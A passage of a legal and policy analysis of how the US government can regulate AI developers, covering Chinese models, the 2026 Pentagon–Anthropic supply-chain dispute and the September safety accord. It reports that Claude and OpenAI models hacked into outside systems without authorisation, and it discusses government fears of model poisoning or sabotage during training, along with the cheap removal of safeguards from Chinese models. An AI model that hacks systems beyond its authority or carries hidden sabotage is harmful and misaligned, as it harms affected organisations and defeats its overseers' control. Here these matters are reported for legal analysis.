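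There were also practical reasons, which make the two cases weaker evidence than they look. Kaspersky's customers could switch to a rival within a day, and few Americans owned a Chinese car. Neither ban left nearly as many angry users who could sue as TikTok's millions, so courts have never properly tested the ICTS rules.

### Three kinds of Chinese AI product

A chatbot that runs on servers in China, such as the one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is the easiest target, because the supplier is under Chinese jurisdiction and Americans' prompts go to China. Commerce could open an ICTS review immediately. The company would argue that prompts are personal communications and answers are informational materials. The Treasury's view that the exception for informational materials protects only existing works would help the government, and so would the fact that chatbot users write to a machine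 rather than to each other, as TikTok users do. But no court has ruled on either point, and American users could still raise the First Amendment. An order limited to where the company stores data would be safer than a ban.

The 2024 Act is a poor fit here. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, it covers only services that have more than a million monthly users and let them see content that other users have made or shared. It therefore doesn't cover a plain chatbot with private conversations.

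An open-weight model, whose weights are published, is much harder to block. Suppose an American company has copied Alibaba's Qwen to its own servers. No data goes to China, and Alibaba may not know that the copy exists. The ICTS definition includes "use" of technology that a Chinese company developed, so read literally it covers this case. But IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property. Alibaba's copyright and licence terms might count as one, though a free licence that requires almost nothing in return is a weak basis for an emergency order. If the company downloaded the model from an American website, it could be hard to argue that anything crossed a border, which weakens both the government's case and the argument for applying the exception for imported information.

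Chinese developers may be making it easier for the US government to use these powers. Some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). An American company that signs and pays for such an agreement is plainly dealing with a foreign national.

The Kaspersky ban worked by cutting off a supplier, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded AI model keeps working. Commerce's car rule is no better as a precedent for banning open weights. It exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own product and kept the changes private. It also exempts older software that Chinese or Russian companies no longer maintain. Commerce would have to drop both exemptions to ban open weights. It could argue that weights are not really open source, since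 nobody can read them as they can read code.

The last kind is an American product built on a Chinese model. Cursor, a coding tool, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The car rule shows that Commerce can look inside a finished American product for foreign software, but it is less clear when a model stops being Chinese. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company, says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses, and a court might reasonably ask who developed the retrained model. Commerce would need a test, perhaps based on how much of the training the American company did, and companies would design their products around it.

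Enforcement would be difficult whatever the test, because anyone can copy a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product, whereas there are only a few dozen carmakers. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with the equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, but concedes that copies of a model are far harder to find. Uko (2026) made the same point in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, after the release of Kimi K3 in July revived talk of a ban.

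Banning American companies from using Chinese models would also do nothing to stop foreign criminals from using them. The committee cites attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. These are better reasons to improve the banks' defences than to stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer customers.

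### What Washington has done about Chinese models

The broadest federal order so far rests on a purchasing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, rather than on IEEPA. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the act to order civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them from their systems. Under the act, a council of agencies reviews a supplier and recommends action. DHS then issues orders for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issue them for their own parts of government (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

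The DHS order to remove DeepSeek also covers other companies' products that contain its technology, but not national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. Counted from July, that period ended about four weeks before DHS published the order on 20 October. Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which has servers in China and collects personal information that the state can access under Chinese law. Those reasons do not apply to a copy of the model that an American contractor runs in the United States. For such copies, DHS said only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". DHS did not need a stronger reason, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys.

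Private use of DeepSeek remains legal (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) expects agencies to have trouble tracking the products that contain it. The order names only one developer, and in September Reuters found a government website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

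Other federal measures have been narrower or have stalled. A December 2025 law restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Texas, New York and Virginia had already barred it from state devices in early 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies that need a licence to receive American goods, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

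Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List might not have achieved much. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing as a step that would effectively block American access to a company's technology. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the list. In September 2026, anyone could download its model, which was the most capable open-weight model for hacking that the U.S. government's standards institute had identified.

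So far the government has only threatened to use IEEPA. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole American intellectual property through distillation. Federal agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of doing this on a huge scale. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property under IEEPA, no American company could pay it or sign a licence with it. It is unsettled whether Moonshot would still have an interest in copies of Kimi that companies had already downloaded.

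AsiaOne reports that by November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether this would become a formal rule. IEEPA lets the government demand records from companies, but requiring them to publish a notice to customers would probably need firmer authority. Still, disclosure suits the problem, since officials cannot sensibly restrict models they cannot find. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, opposes both a general ban and doing nothing, which seems right given how differently the hosted service and the downloaded copy behave.

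### Why a domestic developer is mostly out of reach

Suppose the dangerous model belongs to an American company that built it at home and runs it for American customers. The president could probably declare an emergency by citing foreign hackers who might steal or misuse the model, but he would still have no foreign property to regulate. Almost every large company has some foreign shareholders, but American law generally treats a company's assets as its own and not its shareholders'. A court would be unlikely to find that one foreign share satisfies the requirement of a foreign interest, because the requirement would then exclude hardly anyone.

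The ICTS rules are an even worse fit because they apply to technology from suppliers tied to a foreign adversary. Harvard Law Review notes that Trump designed the 2019 order for imports. Ball and Frazier expected courts to reject both IEEPA and the Communications Act as grounds for mandatory model reviews.

The president has the best chance of using emergency economic powers on American AI developers when they sell to foreign customers. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that he could require developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. A developer would object that its model's answers are exempt as informational materials, as Legion LegalTech argued about Fable. Even if the government won, the developer could stop selling abroad and keep selling the same model in the United States without the evaluation.

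## Government purchasing as a way to set rules for AI companies

Emergency economic powers mostly don't reach a developer with only American customers, but the federal government may be one of those customers. As a buyer, it can ask for things that no statute lets a regulator demand. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested what officials can do when a company refuses, and two federal courts ruled differently.

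### Choosing, setting terms, excluding and punishing

An agency has nearly as much freedom as a private firm when it chooses a supplier. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court accepted that the government may generally decide whom it deals with. The agency must follow competition rules and usually cannot drop a contractor for its opinions, although courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the agency's needs as a customer. But an agency that prefers one company's AI model does not have to find that a rival's model is dangerous.

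The government can ask for more in a contract than it could impose by rule, because a company can decline the work. But the terms must concern what the government is buying or funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that required American groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution, because it governed what they said outside the funded programme. A president who wants the same term in every agency's contracts usually relies on a 1949 law about economical and efficient purchasing, so a safety term needs some connection to economy and efficiency.

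A company excluded from government work loses its right to compete on the same footing as everyone else and usually receives a damaging label, so the Fifth Amendment normally entitles it to notice and a chance to reply before it is excluded. Ordinary debarment rules provide for both, but the statutes on supply chain risk let officials move faster because Congress was worried about spies and saboteurs.

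An official who forbids other companies to deal with a supplier is acting as a regulator rather than as a customer. If the defence secretary tells an aircraft maker not to use Claude for its payroll, he is regulating a purchase in which the Pentagon has no part, and he needs a statute that authorises him to do so. He must also comply with *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into cutting ties with an organisation to punish its speech.

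### What federal contracts require of AI companies

Civilian agencies buy AI under memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers agencies' own use of AI. If a system will be a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Under M-25-22, a memo on purchasing issued the same month, agencies are to avoid depending on one vendor and to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". That memo requires contracts to include terms that large language models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

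These rules could make a chatbot at a benefits office more reliable, but they don't require developers to test frontier models for the ability to hack or design weapons. The April memoranda also exclude national security systems.

The Pentagon writes its own contract terms for AI suppliers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement comes from an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier that accepts this requirement can no longer forbid a use that the law permits, but the Pentagon could still set limits of its own. One contract could therefore allow every lawful use and also require the developer to pass safety tests.

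In principle, a contract could include most of the safety requirements that current law cannot impose directly, such as tests before delivery, protection of model weights, incident reports and access for outside evaluators. The government could refuse to pay a developer that broke its promises, and a developer that lied about compliance to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

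The main weakness is that many terms would apply only to the product the government buys. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers with different safeguards from the public version. A testing requirement in a contract for Claude Gov would not have to change the public version. Terms on how a company protects its model weights would probably have wider effects, since few companies would want to run two security systems.

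### How much leverage the money gives

Direct federal payments to leading AI developers are small compared with the companies' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling. In February 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of its annual revenue. The same $100 million is about 0.025% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, which was about $400 billion. Civilian agencies buy AI too, but a leading developer could afford to lose its federal business even if the federal total were several times larger.

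Defence contractors give the government much more leverage. Anthropic told the court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing, but more than 100 business customers had told it they were worried about being associated with it. Most of the pressure therefore came from what the Pentagon might do to Anthropic's other customers, where the government's legal position was weakest.

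### From negotiation to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always included limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

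In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At their meeting on 24 February, Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act and also threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it did not give in by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

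At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

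The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum written on Monday 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Michael's memorandum described Anthropic's limits as a veto over military operations. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press. He also cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei had told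 the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The evidence did not support the warning about sabotage during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot reach, alter or switch off the copies on military systems. The government offered nothing to contradict this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version during training. That risk is harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect a trained model. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

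### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, from 2011, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. It is part of the 2018 supply chain act that the Department of Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. The law firm Jones Walker notes that challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

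| | Section 3252 (2011) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where it applies | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
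| Anthropic's case | Won in California, 27 August 2026 | Lost in Washington, 25 September 2026 |

### The California judgment of 27 August 2026

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. The administration then removed the label and allowed staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August Lin ruled on the whole case without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

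| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech, under the First Amendment | Won | Officials punished public criticism and did not show they would have acted the same way without it |
| Unfair procedure, under the Fifth Amendment | Won | Anthropic had no notice or chance to reply, and nothing urgent excused this |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Won | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
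| Designation under section 3252 | Won | Anthropic did not fit the definition, Hegseth skipped required steps, and his reasons appeared to be a pretext |
| Agencies' orders to stop using Claude | Won against nine agencies, lost against five | The nine acted without lawful authority; the record did not show final decisions by the other five |
| The president exceeded his powers | Lost | Anthropic did not show that he lacked constitutional authority |

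Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, had taken no part, and Lin ruled in their favour on every claim.

On the First Amendment, the government argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and that Michael had listed its behaviour in the press among his reasons for distrusting it. The limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern. Courts normally give the government more leeway when it manages its contractors, but Lin held that a ban on private dealings goes beyond managing a contract, and that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

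Lin's ruling on procedure drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. Advance notice might also have changed the outcome, since Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

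Lin read section 3252 as applying to covert attacks, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted that none was available in identical letters to six committees, without discussing any alternative. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote the assessment while also negotiating the contract.

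In the claim it lost, Anthropic cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin answered that Anthropic had mentioned four purchasing statutes only in passing and had not sued under any of them, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Her ruling leaves open the possibility that a president could tell agencies to stop buying from a developer for neutral reasons and with fair procedure.

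The judge cancelled the designation and Hegseth's directive, granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who had filed a brief for the government objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch.

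### The Washington ruling and the appeals

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

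Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Anthropic does this whenever it trains a new version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

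The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that any failure to give early notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March and Hegseth considered Anthropic's reply before refusing to change his mind on 3 June. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

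Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought nearby words such as "sabotage" limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her interpretation seems better, because a company that states its limits openly and cannot enforce them is hardly manipulating the product. The majority has a stronger case on motive, because Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon would have kept Claude if Anthropic had signed. But the same email makes it hard to believe he considered the company a security threat.

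The two judgments do not directly conflict because they concern different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors supply, but Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic has no legal force.

Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) reported in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed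 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

### What the government can still require

Lin's judgment leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, switch suppliers, and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. A government that wanted safer AI could use the same freedom to announce that it will buy only from developers that test their models for dangerous abilities and protect their weights. It could apply this rule to every bidder and turn away any company that refuses. A rejected company that had criticised the policy might claim retaliation, but officials would have a good answer if they had also rejected companies that refused without criticising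 it.

Officials could also require contractors to use only approved models in the systems they build for the government. Officials could not use Hegseth's method to control which models those contractors use in unrelated private work. To formally exclude a developer, officials would be wise to first send it their evidence, consider its reply and milder measures, and write down their reasons before announcing a decision. That might take weeks, which is much faster than passing a law.

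If the Washington ruling stands, section 4713 gives officials much more power than section 3252 does as Lin reads it. Every developer shapes its models through training, so an agency could use the majority's definition against almost any developer. Hegseth used section 4713 against a company that insisted on safety limits, and a later secretary might use it against one that refused safety tests.

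## Voluntary agreements backed by compulsory powers

A company that has seen the government bar a rival from government contracts, or block the rival's exports, may agree to do things that no official could order. In 2026 the Trump administration asked AI developers for early access to models, a delayed release and a joint set of safety promises, and they agreed.

### When a request becomes a threat

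A voluntary agreement is ordinarily a promise that a company may lawfully refuse to make. Informal pressure is any attempt by officials to get that promise without a legal order, such as by criticising the company in public or reminding it that Congress is considering a bill. Pressure becomes an unlawful threat when officials convey that they will punish a refusal by using government power in a way the law does not allow.

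Courts have worked out the difference between persuasion and coercion mostly in free speech cases. Under *NRA v. Vullo*, a judge asks whether a reasonable person who knew the context could understand an official's conduct as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at the official's tone, whether the official has authority over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether anyone mentioned consequences, though the threat does not have to be explicit.

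This test is harder to apply to the release of an AI model, because no court has settled whether releasing one is speech. If it is not speech, the company has to show that the threatened act would itself be illegal. An export official may warn a company that it will need a licence unless it fixes a security flaw, provided the flaw would justify requiring one. The same warning would be unlawful if the real aim was to make the company stop criticising the president.

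Few such disputes reach a judge. The main statute for suing federal agencies covers only final action, and a request usually doesn't qualify. Customers are even less likely to have their case heard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing because they had not adequately linked the removal of their posts to pressure from officials rather than to the platforms' own policies.

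### The June order and its 30-day window

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up the framework for early access. Its text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). But the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. His department runs both export controls and CAISI, the government's model-testing centre.

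A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. It discusses a model under development with the government, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. It gives the government access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders.
3. Up to 30 days later, it releases the model to other trusted partners, which the government may help to choose.
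4. It releases the model to the public when it likes.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 30 days run before release to the other partners, so the public could wait longer. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* instead describes them as a period before public release. The order gives officials no power to extend the period or block the model if the tests go badly.

CAISI was already testing models before release. On 5 May the administration announced voluntary agreements between the centre and several leading developers, according to the consultancy EY. The centre's tests also cover biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), whereas the June order selects models only by their hacking ability.

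Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (quoted by the law firm King & Spalding). Lawyers who advise developers took it more seriously. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) described it as a possible foundation for more substantial oversight. The order imposes no legal duties, so Sanders was right on that point. But a government that has built a classified benchmark and a secure way to receive models would find it much easier to make testing compulsory later.

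### GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's undertakings

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. This request was separate from the new framework, which was not yet finished, and OpenAI could have refused it without breaking any law.

But the export letter to Anthropic was two weeks old and still partly in force, and if Commerce's theory was right, it applied equally to OpenAI's foreign users. A judge using the factors from the speech cases would count that context against the government, and would then ask what officials had said. Asking for two more weeks to test a model is persuasion, but it probably becomes a threat if officials add that OpenAI has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, since it would have taken much of the blame if criminals had used a new model in a serious attack.

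Anthropic had less choice, because it was negotiating while Commerce's controls were blocking its products. Its undertakings resemble the conditions of an export licence but have a different legal effect. A company that breaks a licence condition violates the export rules and faces penalties. If Anthropic broke its undertakings, Commerce would have to send another letter and would need a security reason to do so, though the first letter shows that it could act quickly.

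### The order and the accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a document on safety and a separate executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. Agencies must use the new term in official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The change of name places no duty on developers for now, but the definition could matter if Congress adopted it, because it might determine which systems a statute covers.

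Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of safety commitments. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of controls, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its wording.

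| Layer | What each company promised | What the reported wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, and to make sure they do not hack into systems | Which results should stop a release |
| Internal checking team | To give a team the power to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | How independent the team is of the people building the models |
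| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | When the committee must tell the government |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

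The promise about hacking responded to the summer's containment failures. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (described in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is accurate, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but executives ignored their warnings. The board committee is the layer best suited to that problem, because it gives worried staff and auditors someone other than those executives to report to.

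Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called the accord only "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism of the September text is fair, because a company could meet all four promises with a narrow audit by a friendly firm. The administration and the companies agreed on some deadlines in December, but these are not binding either.

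The reported text contains no penalty for a breach, though other laws might supply one. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deceptive, because the companies presented these controls as a reason for customers to trust them. Investors in a listed company could sue if it falsely told them that it had followed the accord. In either case, a breach would be hard to prove because the promises are so vague. Officials would be more likely to use export controls or government purchasing to punish a company that embarrassed them.

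### Licensing without a licensing law

The advocacy group ARI argues that these measures together amount to de facto licensing. A developer that knows Commerce can stop its model on a Friday evening shows the model to officials first, waits for their reaction and delays the release if they ask. Frazier and Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order and its background *AI Governance by Phone Call*. A phone call gives developers none of the published standards, decision deadlines or appeal rights that a licensing statute would normally provide.

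Defenders of the arrangement reply that companies remain free to refuse. Trump's disclaimer of a mandatory licence supports them, as does the cut from 90 days to 30, which suggests that the industry had bargaining power. Developers also benefit from early testing, since government experts may find a flaw before criminals do. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that taking part may become an industry norm, which can happen without any threat.

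Anthropic's experience is the best evidence of how free that choice is, and it does not fit either account neatly. If the administration is right that the export letter followed Anthropic's refusal to hold its models back, refusing a request can have serious consequences. But if the government had also approved Fable before its release, as a person close to the company said, Anthropic cooperated with the tests and still lost its product three days after launch. A licence would at least have given it some assurance that it could keep selling. Calling the arrangement licensing is a little generous to the government, because developers bear much of the burden of a licence without the legal certainty.

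The pressure also varies with the company. A developer with foreign customers, foreign staff and federal contracts has much more to lose by refusing than one that keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself, although officials may worry more about the model that is kept private.

### Section 708 and agreements among competitors

Joint safety promises create a different legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety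 talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work need not wait for one.

The suit looks weak if it rests on public statements alone. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives who say similar things may just agree about the danger. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. Amodei's request for a waiver arguably helps the defence, because it suggests he did not think the companies could yet make such a deal.

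The president has no general power to waive antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue for triple damages. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, one of the parts of the Act that never expire, comes closest to what Amodei wanted. It gives companies a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones, for agreements that the president initiates. Shipping companies have used it to plan how they would carry military cargo together in a war.

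The government has to follow a set procedure:

1. The president makes the finding of a possible direct threat that Trump made about munitions in June. A president could probably make a similar one about AI-assisted attacks on power grids.
2. A federal official chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission attend, and the public normally gets seven days' notice.
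3. The official in charge certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
4. The attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

An agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it. A company that relies on the defence must prove that it acted within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

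Trump's signature does not give the September accord this protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and that no other way was valid. Nothing in the accord's reported wording suggests that it followed the section 708 procedure. A new agreement also could not protect the companies from the subscribers' suit, which concerns their earlier conduct.

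Section 708 agreements must help the country's defence through "the development of preparedness programs" and the expansion of productive capacity and supply. That wording fits some safety commitments much better than others. No court has ruled on any of the commitments discussed below.

| Joint commitment | Antitrust risk without section 708 | Fit with section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about jailbreaks and incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans | Good, where it helps to protect critical infrastructure |
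| Common tests and audit standards | Usually low, but higher if they shut out smaller rivals | Good, for tests of hacking or weapons skills |
| Delaying models until defenders have fixed the flaws those models can find | High, because customers wait longer for a product | Plausible, as a preparedness measure |
| Capping or pausing training | High, because rivals agree to produce less | Poor, because the statute speaks of expanding capacity |

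Safety would be a poor defence for the last two in an ordinary antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and left that judgement to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. A lawyer for the government might answer that a pause is a preparedness programme because it gives banks and hospitals time to strengthen their defences, but that reading stretches a law about mobilising industry. The defence would also not bind European competition authorities.

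Altman therefore seems to be right about most safety work, which companies can do together at modest risk if their lawyers set limits on the discussion. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November for *AI & Antitrust* also opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Amodei's worry seems more justified for an agreement to slow down, which carries the greatest legal risk and is the hardest to fit within section 708.

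## What COVID-19 showed about governing by emergency power

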